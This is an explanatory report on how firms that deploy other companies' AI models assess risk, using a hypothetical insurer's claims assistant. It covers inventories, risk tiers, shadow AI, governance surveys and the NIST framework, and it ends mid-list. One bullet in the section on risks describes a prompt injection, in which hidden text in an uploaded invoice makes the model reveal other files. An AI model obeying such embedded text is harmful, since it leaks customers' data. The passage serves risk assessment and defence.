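# How companies that do not build AI assess the risks of the models they deploy

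## What a company takes on when it deploys someone else's model

Third-party AI is AI that an organisation uses but did not build. A bank with a chatbot on its website and a hospital with software that drafts clinical letters usually depend on a model that another company trained. They can seldom inspect the model, but they have to deal with the complaints when its mistakes affect their customers or patients. Companies therefore carry out AI risk assessments, in which they try to judge beforehand what could go wrong, how much it would matter and what they could do about it. Most of the methods come from older practices, such as the checks that banks make on outsourced computing. These methods fit AI imperfectly, mainly because the information about a single product is spread across several companies.

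### From model provider to deployer

The model provider trains a model and offers it to others through an online interface or as downloadable weights (the numbers that training produces). The vendor sells a product that includes AI. The deployer uses that product in its own work or to serve its customers. One company can hold two of these roles, and a separate cloud company often hosts the model.

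A hypothetical insurer buys a claims assistant from a software vendor, which runs it on another company's model. Customers write in about burst pipes and dented cars, and the assistant tells them what their policy covers and which documents to send. It answers 50,000 messages a month. The insurer signs a contract only with the vendor and may never speak to the model provider.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which uses company announcements and press reports to trace links between companies, lists Adobe as a customer for AI models on Google's cloud, and the Chinese company Ant Group as a large customer for models on Microsoft's. A firm that licenses Adobe's software may therefore rely on a model from Google's cloud without having dealt with Google. Sometimes the vendor also changes the model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of AI legal assistants,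 whose sellers fine-tune a general model by training it further on legal material. The provider supplies the base model and the computing power, and the seller supplies the data and the expertise.

In February 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance calls for due diligence from three groups of businesses: those that supply inputs (data, computing, capital); those that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems; and those that use them, including banks and manufacturers with no technology business of their own. Most of its examples concern the second group, which may also include users that modify a model for their own purposes.

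### The model is only part of what the insurer runs

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) looked for agreed definitions of the two terms. They screened 896 academic records, kept 37, and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of a system and 43 of a model, many of which left the boundary between the two unclear. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

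In the insurer's case, the system includes the vendor's written instructions to the model, the policy documents the assistant searches, the filter that blocks some replies, and the chat window. It also makes sense for a risk assessment to count the staff who take over when the assistant gets stuck.

A deployer can introduce a fault into a sound model, or inherit a fault that no change to the surrounding product will remove. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that components of their system had drawn out the behaviour. In Italy in 2023, by contrast, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind its model. OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures, although the data may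 have remained embedded in the model.

Components can also cause problems in combination. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical mental health chatbot at a company. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to one. The employee was having an ordinary bad day, but it leads to a formal workplace report. This can happen without any component malfunctioning, so testing each one alone could miss the problem.

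### What each company can see

| | Usually knows | Usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How it trained the model; results of general tests; planned changes | Who uses the claims assistant, for what, and with what results |
| Vendor | Its instructions, filters and data connections; faults that its clients report | Details of the training; what happens to a customer after a bad answer |
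| Deployer (the insurer) | Its customers, its policies, its complaints, the cost of an error | Details of the training; much of what the vendor has built around the model |

Neumann and Singh point out that typically nobody sees the whole, because each party sees only the components it manages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the same split in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. According to its chapter *Framing Risk* (2023), developers often lack information about how customers will use a system, and deployers may not realise that their own use carries risks the developer never considered. The two may also measure risk differently, so a reassuring score from one may be irrelevant to the other's concerns.

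Suppose the insurer wants to know whether the assistant gives worse answers to people writing in a second language. The insurer holds the customer records, but the vendor may hold the logs of what the assistant searched and which replies its filter blocked. If the answers are worse because of how the model was trained, only the model provider can fix the problem at its source.

Public documents leave out much of what a company needs to know about a model it deploys. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 indicators of disclosure, and the average score was about 41. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release and with what effect. They published plenty of test results, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed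 how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a buyer cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or training on the test questions. The average in 2024 was 58, but the index team has since rewritten the indicators and changed the set of companies, so the low 2025 average matters more than the size of the fall.

Buyers have some choice here. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and developers that sell mainly to businesses scored higher than the rest. Buyers can also inspect a model more closely if its weights are downloadable, but Neumann and Singh note that the software around an open model can remain just as opaque.

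*The hidden fragility of AI supply chains*, an opinion piece by Gözüküçük-Ugurlu for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that many companies respond to these risks by relying on contract wording and familiar large suppliers. The argument is based on professional judgement rather than data, but it is a plausible account of what a busy purchasing department does.

### What can go wrong

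The main kinds of risk are easy to illustrate with the claims assistant:

- Wrong outputs: the assistant tells a customer that her policy excludes flood damage when it covers it, and she never claims.
- Unfair outcomes: people who write fluent English get full explanations, while others get vague ones and abandon valid claims.
- Leaked data: a reply to one customer contains another customer's medical details.
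- Security attacks: someone uploads a repair invoice with hidden text, which the model treats as an instruction to reveal other files.
- Legal liability: a customer relies on a wrong answer and sues the insurer, whichever company caused the error.
- Dependence on a supplier: the model provider withdraws the model, and the vendor has to move the assistant to another one that the insurer has never tested.

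One event can belong under several of these headings. The company's exposure can also grow without any change to the model. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) records a discussion among software security practitioners who worried about the connectors that give AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software, access to internal systems. They said that tools that can fetch a company's code or documents extend the supply chain in ways that are hard to see. If the vendor connects the claims assistant to the insurer's archive, files from the archive could then leak through the assistant, which was not possible before.

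A company that deploys someone else's model will find it hard to avoid some dependence on the supplier. Closed models tie customers to a platform, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), while openly available ones may lack long-term support. A company that downloads the weights controls when the model changes but takes on more of the maintenance.

### Likelihood, severity, controls and residual risk

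NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Companies usually assess inherent risk, which is the level before any safeguards, and then residual risk, which is the level that remains once safeguards, called controls, are in place.

With invented numbers for the insurer, it works like this:

1. One answer in 100 is wrong, which makes 500 wrong answers a month.
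2. Most of these are harmless, but one in 20 wrongly tells a customer that the policy does not cover a loss. That is 25 customers a month.
3. The average loss is $2,000, so the inherent risk is about $50,000 a month in claims that customers should have received.
4. As a control, an employee reads every refusal before it goes out and catches four errors in five.
5. Five customers a month still get a wrong refusal. The residual risk is about $10,000 a month.

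Someone at the insurer then has to accept the remaining risk, pay for more controls or give up that use of the model. NIST calls the readiness to bear risk "risk tolerance" and lets each organisation set its own level.

The model provider's general tests cannot supply the error rate in the first step, because they contain neither the insurer's policies nor its customers' questions. The total also does not show who bears the loss, and the five remaining errors might fall on the same group of people month after month. When companies cannot predict how many errors will occur, they often use ratings such as low, medium and high. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* explains that, under guidelines Singapore proposed in November 2025, financial institutions would similarly rate both inherent and residual risk by impact, complexity and reliance on the AI.

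A full assessment of bought AI goes roughly in this order:

1. List the AI in use, decide which uses need a closer look, and settle who can stop one.
2. Choose a method, such as NIST's voluntary framework or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that comes with the option of a certificate.
3. Check the vendor and its product.
4. Test the system on the company's own cases before launch.
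5. Work out which duties the law places on the provider and which on the deployer.
6. Agree in the contract who pays for which losses.
7. Monitor the system after launch, including when the model changes or disappears.

The OECD's version has six steps: put responsible conduct into policy, identify harms, prevent or reduce them, track results, communicate, and help remedy the harm. The OECD considers existing AI frameworks less thorough on this last step, and a company can complete all seven items above without deciding what it owes a customer the assistant misled.

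### Which evidence deserves more trust

It is much easier to find out what companies should do than what they do. The available evidence, from stronger to weaker, is roughly this:

1. Supervisors' inspections. Officials can demand documents and question staff. They visit few firms, though, mostly in regulated industries, and often choose them for a reason.
2. Regulators' surveys, such as the one that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run among UK financial firms. The firms describe themselves, but to a body that can check the answers.
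3. Academic interviews and surveys. Researchers normally publish their methods and have less to sell, but they depend on small groups of volunteers.
4. Consultancy surveys. Samples can be large. The consultancy also sells advice on the problem it is measuring.
5. Surveys by sellers of governance software. The commercial interest is more direct still, and readers often learn little about who answered.

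This is a rule of thumb. A careful consultancy survey can be better than a careless academic one, and some work falls between the categories. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), by a team from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024. The team published its questions and scoring, which makes the effects of self-report easy to see. Only top executives could answer, and they may know that a testing policy exists without knowing whether anyone follows it. The survey left out companies with annual revenue below $499 million and concentrated on those that had identified AI risks or expected AI regulation within five years, so its results should not be generalised to all businesses. For practical safeguards, the researchers counted only measures against risks that the respondent had marked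 as relevant, so a company that recognises one risk and handles it fully can outscore a company that recognises eight and is halfway through dealing with them.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) is based on answers from 50 people who publish models and 95 who reuse them, so its figures are imprecise even if everyone answered honestly. With 95 respondents drawn at random, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 40% to 60%, and with 50 respondents the range is about 36% to 64%. But the researchers found their respondents on Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code. Developers there may have little in common with an insurer's purchasing department, and a larger sample from the same sites would not fix that.

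Executives tend to describe their own company's practice too favorably, while a firm that sells governance software benefits from headlines about how unprepared companies are. These two errors often push in opposite directions, but they will not neatly cancel out.

### The review of 161 studies

The broadest academic summary is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026), which reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work with AI in companies. "Responsible AI" here covers fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and related concerns. The team began with 45 papers it already knew, searched databases for work from 2018 to August 2025, followed the citations, and sorted the findings into themes. Most of this literature records what people say about their work. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 papers with an average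 of 27 participants, and another 28 papers used surveys. Only three relied on contextual inquiry, which means watching and questioning people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

The review finds real progress. Before about 2022, fairness testing and documentation often depended on one motivated employee. Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated roles, established procedures and regular use of software tools. But problems persist. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack expertise or training, and more than 120 report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. More than 100 found the available guidance and tools too general for the task. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked. These are counts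 of papers, so they don't show what share of companies have each problem.

The evidence leans heavily towards the United States. By one count in the review, 130 of the 161 papers include participants from the US, 62 from the UK or elsewhere in Europe, and nine from Asia. Another passage gives the US share of recruitment as 38.42% and does not reconcile the figures, so the size of the imbalance is uncertain, though there is little doubt that it favours the US. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells AI, and all nine had published studies of the kind under review.

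The larger limitation for a company that only buys AI is that the studies concentrate on machine learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers, who mostly build or adapt systems. Deng and colleagues name procurement staff among the neglected roles, say that supply chains received "relatively limited attention", and note that most of the studies concern older predictive systems rather than generative AI. They don't separate companies that buy AI from companies that make it in any of their main counts. Reuel and colleagues did ask respondents whether they built models, modified them or used them unchanged. More surveys would need to make this distinction before anyone could say much about buyers as a group.

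In two of the studies in the review, work on making AI systems explainable won support inside the companies building them once customers were visibly asking for it.

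## How a company decides which AI uses to assess, and who can stop them

The hypothetical insurer knows about its claims assistant because it signed a contract for it, but it may not know that a claims handler pastes medical letters into a personal ChatGPT account, or that last month's update to its email software added a button that drafts replies. The company has to find these uses before it can assess them, and someone needs the authority to block them.

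### From request to named owner

At the insurer, a typical process would run like this:

1. Request or discovery. The claims department asks for the assistant, or the security team notices an unfamiliar AI service in network records or expense claims.
2. Inventory entry. Someone adds the system to the AI inventory, the company's list of the AI systems it uses.
3. Risk tier. A few questions place the use in a class, such as low, medium or high, which decides how thorough the review will be.
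4. Review. Security staff look at what the system can reach and how an attacker could misuse it. Privacy staff ask what personal data leaves the company and how long the vendor keeps it. Lawyers check the contract and the applicable laws, and risk staff judge whether the controls are good enough.
5. Decision. The company approves the use, refuses it or attaches conditions. For the claims assistant, one condition might be that an employee checks every refusal.
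6. Owner. One named person answers for the system from then on and reports any change in how people use it.

The inventory should list systems rather than models. If the same model runs both the claims assistant and a tool that drafts marketing emails, the insurer needs two entries, because a claims mistake could cost a customer thousands of dollars, while a mistake in a marketing email is mostly embarrassing.

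The insurer could set the tier with a simple rule:

- High: an output can affect what a person receives or pays, or their health, job or legal rights.
- Medium: the use is not high, but the system handles personal or confidential data, or can send a message, make a payment or change a record before a person checks it.
- Low: everything else.

Here are the inventory entries for the claims assistant and for a tool that writes up staff meetings:

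| | Claims assistant | Meeting-notes tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tells customers what their policy covers | Records and summarises staff meetings |
| Owner | Head of claims | Head of office technology |
| Data | Policies, customers' messages, some medical details | Voices, names, whatever staff discuss |
| Who could suffer from an error | Customers | Mostly staff |
| Sends anything out unchecked | Yes, unless the insurer adds a check | No |
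| Tier | High | Medium |

The tier should reflect inherent risk (the risk before any safeguards) rather than residual risk (the risk that remains with them in place). Otherwise the claims department could get a lower tier by promising that an employee will check refused claims, and so avoid the review that would test whether those checks work.

A tier can also go out of date. Suppose the personnel department starts using the meeting-notes tool to record disciplinary hearings. Somebody could now lose their job because of an error in a summary, so this use belongs in the high tier, although the software is the same. The rule also relies on honest answers from the person making the request, who usually wants a quick approval, so it makes sense for risk staff to check a sample of the uses rated low.

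Tiers save a lot of work. Suppose the insurer has 200 uses of AI, and a full review of a high-tier use takes 40 hours of staff time, while a medium-tier review takes 8 hours and a low-tier review takes half an hour. Full reviews for all 200 would take 8,000 hours, or more than four people working for a year. If 30 uses are high-tier, 70 are medium and 100 are low, the total falls to 1,810 hours, or about a year's work for one person.

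Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), from an accounting and advisory firm that surveyed 950 business leaders, says central review bodies get overwhelmed as AI uses multiply. This is the firm's judgement rather than a survey result, but other evidence is consistent with it. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It found that 87% thought AI projects need faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also wanted approval, monitoring and control to be more effective. Doing both with the same staff is hard unless the easy cases take less time.

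Organisations that take the last step, naming an owner, tend to have better governance in general. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a consultancy survey of about 500 organisations, those with a clearly accountable function for responsible AI averaged a maturity score of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without one. This doesn't show that naming an owner improves the rest, because companies that take the subject seriously probably name owners and do other things well too. Having an owner may also raise the score directly, since governance is one of the areas McKinsey scores.

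### Tools that employees bring themselves

Shadow AI is AI that employees use without the organisation's approval or knowledge. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, look at one form, in which employees use personal accounts with services such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for work. These accounts are outside the company's login system and security controls. The company usually has little idea what employees paste in, how the service stores it, or whether an answer influenced a decision.

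Employees turn to personal tools when the approved ones are slow, unavailable or badly suited to the task. Bello and Hastings write that if a company bans personal tools and offers no usable alternative, employees tend to keep using them secretly. Pogorelec quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who understands the security problem but says blocking access does not work: "I do upload our business and company information to my AI app."

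Bello and Hastings also built a model of how much different safeguards help. They start from the gap between what existing AI frameworks cover on paper and what a company can enforce, and assume that only a quarter of the coverage survives when the account belongs to the employee. They then list seven families of technical control, such as software that stops confidential text from leaving a laptop, and calculate:

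remaining gap = starting gap × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven controls in place)

With three of the seven controls, the gap shrinks by about 39%, and with all seven it shrinks by 90%. A ban with no technical controls leaves the gap unchanged, but only because the formula assigns no effect to a ban. Bello and Hastings say that the model shows the direction of an effect rather than its measured size. The research they cite on why employees use these tools is a better argument against relying on a ban.

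Estimates of how common shadow AI is depend heavily on who answers. In the survey that Pogorelec describes, 31% of the decision-makers reported unapproved tools in use. Dataconomy reports a survey of 235 security chiefs and other senior security leaders at large enterprises, about three-quarters of whom had discovered unauthorised, unmonitored AI tools that held login credentials or elevated access. Security staff look for such tools, so they probably find more of them than a sales director does. Saviynt, one of the two organisations behind the second survey, sells software for controlling this kind of access.

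Checking network records and expense claims can help a company find AI tools that staff use without approval, and so can an amnesty for staff who come forward. None of these methods will reliably catch an employee who types a customer's details into an AI tool on their own phone.

### AI that arrives in software the company already has

A vendor can add AI to a product that the company approved years ago. Nobody makes a new purchase, so nobody files a request, and the inventory still lists the product as ordinary software or leaves it out.

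Ncontracts (2026), which sells vendor-management software to financial firms, surveyed 173 financial services professionals between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 72% were only partially aware of which of their vendors use AI, and none felt extremely confident about managing the risk. "Partially aware" could describe a bank that has checked 280 of its 300 vendors or one that has checked 20, but either bank would still have some AI that nobody there has assessed.

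Larger firms did not feel much better prepared. According to MBA NewsLink's *AI Vendor Risk Ties Cybersecurity as Top Concern for Financial Institutions*, 73% of the organisations with more than 5,000 employees fell into the survey's lowest confidence tiers. Staffing is part of the problem. In 63% of the firms, one or two full-time employees handled all vendor risk, and 13% had no dedicated staff. More than half of the firms managed at least 300 vendors. Two people with 300 vendors can spend about a day and a half a year on each, and AI is only one of the risks they have to assess.

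Ncontracts also found that firms managing vendors by hand were 71% more likely to be criticised by the officials who examine them. This finding deserves less weight, because it favours the kind of product Ncontracts sells and because only 10% of the sample, about 17 firms, still relied on spreadsheets.

The insurer can reduce the problem by asking both existing and new vendors about AI, and by requiring them to give notice before they switch on a new AI feature. If the software allows it, an administrator can also keep new features off until someone has reviewed them.

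### Agents that employees build

Many office products now let employees build their own AI agents without writing code. A claims handler at an insurer might build one that reads incoming emails and updates the claim file. Because the insurer has already approved the product, no one submits a request for the agent. The inventory may therefore list the product only once, even if staff have used it to build 40 agents that have different access and can fail in different ways.

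The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives in August and September 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that two-thirds of the companies allowed employees to develop or deploy agents in some form, and that only 60% of those had formal, organisation-wide policies for it. So roughly 27% of all the companies did so without such a policy. Half said they did not have a high level of visibility into what employees were doing with agents.

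Applying the tiering rule to each agent would help here. An agent that sorts the handler's own inbox could be approved with a short form, while one that changes claim files would need a full review, whoever built it.

### Who decides, and who can stop a running system

The head of claims knows the work best but wants the project to succeed, and may have promised savings from it. A risk officer is more independent but knows less about claims. A committee of security, legal, privacy and risk staff has broader expertise, though it may meet only once a month. The board has the most authority but the least time for details. The insurer could therefore reasonably let department heads approve low-tier uses, the risk officer decide on medium-tier uses, and the committee decide on high-tier ones. The board would set how much risk the company accepts and get regular reports on high-tier uses.

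A company needs a separate rule for stopping a system that is already running. If complaints on a Saturday show that the assistant is wrongly telling customers their flood damage is not covered, someone needs the authority to take the chat window off the website that day, without waiting for the committee. That person also needs the technical means, since the vendor runs the assistant.

Technology companies differ on who can stop an AI project. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 500 business leaders at US technology firms with at least 5,000 employees. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders could independently halt a high-priority or revenue-generating project that failed the company's safety and ethical standards. Another 42% said the board or chief executive would have to step in or approve. Needing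 that approval may work well enough for a new project, but it could be slow when a system already in use has to be stopped outside working hours.

Formal authority is also limited to the projects that reach the people who hold it. In the same poll, 70% of the leaders said their company manages AI approvals centrally, but they reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight. Many of these firms build AI as well as buy it, so the figures may not apply to an insurer or a hospital.

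A broader survey by EY and the research firm Oxford Economics covered 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. Only 6% had what EY considers full controls, meaning monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their agents.

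Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with full controls said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the rest. This is modest evidence that the controls work, because the group with full controls has only about 105 members in total and both groups reported their own results.

Boards often approve spending on AI without setting terms for it. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* reports that 75% of boards had approved major AI investments, but Grant Thornton found that 48% had not set expectations for AI governance and 46% had not made AI risk part of their continuing oversight. In Grant Thornton's *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits*, only 11% of respondents said their board had done three basic things: attended briefings on AI, set expectations for policy or governance, and built AI into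 regular oversight. Only 13 of the 950 respondents were chief executives or managing partners, and most of the others worked in operations, finance and IT. Many were probably describing meetings they do not attend, so some boards may do more than respondents reported.

### Policies that companies bypass

In September 2026 EY (2026) released another survey, this time of senior AI executives, and concluded that controls were not keeping pace with deployment. It covered 202 decision-makers at US public companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, according to EconoTimes. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, reports that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, while 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. The 26% figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because it leaves out companies that wrongly believe they can detect all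 such agents.

Companies also knowingly skip the process. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of the decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster. Slow reviews may be one reason. In an IBM survey cited by EconoTimes, 75% of respondents said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action based on AI. Another is commercial pressure: 85% of the leaders in EY's technology poll said their company puts speed to market first and manages the risks as it goes, while 15% prioritised exhaustive checks before launch.

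A company that skipped one review in three years counts toward the 47% just as much as one that skips most of them, so the figure does not show how often companies skip reviews. But it does mean that a policy, even one backed by a committee, is weak evidence that anyone assessed a particular system.

Neely also reports that 92% of organisations that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews went on to change decisions about deployment. This is a good reason to hold the reviews, but the 92% is a share of organisations, not of AI systems. An organisation that reviewed 50 systems and found a problem in one would still count. Companies may also choose their most worrying projects for formal review, and EY sells assurance services. Even so, a company should be suspicious of a review process that never changes a decision, which is roughly Neely's advice.

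### Why surveys disagree about how common governance is

EY's 98% looks high next to some other survey results. PwC, another large accounting and consulting firm, surveys chief executives around the world each year. Its *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026) reports that only 51% of companies had formalised their approach to AI risk. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* reports a PEX Network survey of more than 200 professionals, in which 43% of organisations had an AI governance policy, 25% were introducing one and 29% had none.

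| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, September 2026 | 202 AI decision-makers at large US public companies | Has a formal AI governance policy | 98% |
| PwC | Chief executives worldwide | Has formalised its approach to AI risk | 51% |
| AI, Data & Analytics Network | More than 200 professionals | Has an AI governance policy | 43% |
| McKinsey | People responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations | Maturity score out of 4 | 2.3 on average |
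| Grant Thornton | 950 senior leaders in ten industries | Very confident of passing an independent AI governance audit within 90 days | 22% |

The difference between the EY and PwC results is too large to be due to chance. If EY had drawn its 202 respondents at random, the margin of error around its 98% would be about two points.

The choice of respondents probably explains much more. EY surveyed AI decision-makers, and a company that has one is likely to have a policy already, which that person may have written. In EY's sample, 91% of companies used AI agents. PwC's survey includes companies that have done much less with AI, and 56% of the chief executives it surveyed said AI had neither increased their revenue nor lowered their costs. PwC suggests that the lack of a formal approach to risk may be keeping companies from using AI more widely. Limited use could also explain the lack of a formal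 approach, since a company that barely uses AI has little reason to write rules for it.

Company size also matters, because large public companies have auditors, regulators and legal departments that expect written policies. In the survey described by Pogorelec, 90% of respondents at companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion said they needed a better approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI, compared with 70% at larger companies. The overall figure was 87%, which implies that about 85% of respondents worked at the smaller companies. With more respondents from the larger companies, the overall figure would have been lower, even if the percentage in each group had stayed the same.

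The surveys also differ in wording. A company can adopt a policy in an afternoon by approving a document, while a formalised approach to risk suggests that people follow some procedure. A retailer with a two-page policy on the use of chatbots, but no inventory of its AI uses, risk tiers or assigned owners, could truthfully answer yes to EY and no to PwC, and would presumably score badly with McKinsey.

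McKinsey's score is more informative than a yes or no because it rates different parts of the work separately. The average rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026, but only about a third of organisations reached level 3 or higher in strategy, governance or controls on AI agents. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2026 survey added an area for agents to the four used in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, which gives the earlier result. Since agent controls are among the weaker areas, adding them probably lowered the 2026 average, so the improvement may be real.

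News reports can make the disagreement look larger. Grant Thornton found that 78% of leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Axios reported this as nearly eight in ten executives saying that their company could not pass one. That is a much stronger claim, because the 78% would also include anyone who was fairly confident of passing. The respondents also had no shared idea of what the audit would require. Grant Thornton acknowledges that no widely accepted standard for such an audit exists yet, although companies can choose among many frameworks to prepare for one.

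## How companies use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

One of the best-known frameworks for assessing AI risks is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The US Congress asked for it in a 2020 law, and NIST wrote it for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Companies can adopt it voluntarily, in whole or in part. It lists results a company should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of its AI systems. The company decides how to achieve them and how much risk to accept.

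### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: set the company's rules, roles and limits for AI risk.
- Map: establish what a system is for, what it consists of and whom it could affect.
- Measure: test the system and track its risks.
- Manage: decide what to do about each risk, do it, and respond when something goes wrong.

The functions are divided into 19 categories, which contain 72 subcategories that each describe an outcome. The category Measure 2, for example, concerns whether a system is trustworthy, and its 13 subcategories include security (2.7), privacy (2.10) and fairness (2.11). For the insurer, Measure 2.11 would mean checking whether the claims assistant gives worse answers to people who write in a second language, and keeping the results.

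The insurer probably already does some of this. Its inventory belongs under Govern 1.6, its risk tiers under Govern 1.3, and its rule about who can take the chat window off the website on a weekend under Manage 2.4. It may have skipped Manage 2.1, which includes considering alternatives that don't use AI. A good search page for policy documents might answer many of the same questions with less risk.

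NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern, continue to Map, and repeat the work as systems and their uses change. Govern mostly concerns the whole company, while the other three functions can apply to one system at a time. If the insurer has 30 high-tier uses, it would fill in the 19 Govern subcategories once and the other 53 for each use, which makes 1,609 entries. But NIST lets organisations choose which subcategories to use, so the insurer could keep the full set for its riskiest systems and a shorter set for the rest.

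### The parts about third parties

Six of the 72 subcategories deal directly with technology or data from other companies. They belong to Govern 6, Map 4 and Manage 3.

Govern 6.1 calls for policies on third-party risks, including infringement of intellectual property. In its Playbook, a collection of suggested actions, NIST recommends policies on what the company should know about a bought system (such as its training data and limitations), how to test it, and whether it comes with complete instructions. To apply this, the insurer could make it a rule not to buy a high-tier product unless the vendor names the underlying model and allows testing. A rule about training data would be harder to apply, because the vendor may not know what the model provider used. NIST also suggests that companies can govern bought systems as they would their own, but this is hard to do when they can't see the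 model or the vendor's instructions to it.

Govern 6.2 covers contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems. An insurer whose AI assistant answers 50,000 customer messages a month might plan for staff to answer them if the assistant goes down. If an employee can answer ten messages an hour, this would take 5,000 hours a month, or about 31 people working full time. Unless the insurer has that many people available, it needs a different plan, such as answering only urgent messages and sending other customers to a web form.

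Map 4.1 covers finding the technical and legal risks in each component, including third-party software and data, and Map 4.2 covers listing the controls on those components. The insurer would list the model, the vendor's instructions, the filter, and the connections to its policy documents and anything else, then note the controls on each. A missing control is easier to spot in a list like this than in a general description of "the chatbot".

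Manage 3.1 calls for regular monitoring of third-party resources. The Playbook's warning signs include an irregular release schedule, sparse documentation and poor handling of software changes. NIST also recommends retiring third-party systems whose risks exceed the company's tolerance. Manage 3.2 extends the monitoring to pre-trained models that a company uses for development. In the insurer's case, the vendor builds on such a model, so the vendor would do most of this monitoring and the insurer would need to ask for the results.

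### One record for each function

NIST does not prescribe a form for any of this. For the claims assistant, the insurer might keep records like these:

| Subcategory | Record | What the insurer can fill in | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.2 | If the assistant fails, the head of claims takes it offline and staff answer urgent messages | Who decides, who takes over, which messages are urgent | Vendor: how to switch it off, and who answers the phone at weekends |
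| Map 4.1 | List of components, with the model's name and version | Policy documents, customer data, its own connections | Vendor: model version, instructions, filter. Provider: origin of the training data |
| Measure 2.3 | 2,000 past questions, 20 wrong answers, one of them a wrong refusal | Questions, correct answers, the count of errors | Vendor: a test copy with the same settings customers will get |
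| Manage 1.4 | About five wrong refusals a month remain after staff checks | Cost of an error, who accepts the risk | Vendor and provider: notice of changes that would make the estimate out of date |

The insurer can do much of this alone, including most of the work on how errors affect its customers. It depends on others to explain what caused an error and to warn it when the assistant changes. If the vendor refuses to name the model, the insurer can still test the assistant, but it won't know whether the assistant has changed since the test.

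A record can also satisfy the wording of a subcategory and still be nearly useless. The test above found one wrong refusal in 2,000 questions, which matches the insurer's estimate of 25 a month before staff checks. But even if the questions were a random sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about one to about 140 a month. NIST calls for measures of uncertainty alongside test results, and here the uncertainty matters more than the estimate. The insurer would need a larger test, or one that focuses on questions where a wrong refusal is likely.

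The provider's own results may not show the deployer's risk. NIST warns that a model's developer may measure risk differently from the company deploying it, and may not be open about how. Suppose a new version of the model cuts the assistant's wrong answers from 500 a month to 400, but the share that wrongly tell customers they have no cover rises from one in 20 to one in ten. The provider can truthfully report 20% fewer errors. Before staff checks, however, these wrong refusals rise from 25 to 40 a month, and at $2,000 each the monthly loss rises from $50,000 to $80,000.

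### The profile for generative AI

The 2023 framework covers all kinds of AI, and profiles adapt it to a particular technology or setting. The main profile for a company buying a chatbot is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as NIST AI 600-1. It covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

The profile lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Some, such as help with making biological weapons, hardly concern the insurer. Others apply to the claims assistant: confidently false answers (which NIST calls confabulation), leaks of personal data, biased results, people trusting the system too much, and weak security. The twelfth, "value chain and component integration", covers untraceable third-party components and improperly vetted suppliers.

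For each subcategory it covers, the profile suggests actions. Several are specific enough for a buyer to use:

- Record the underlying model, its version and how the company gets access to it in the inventory.
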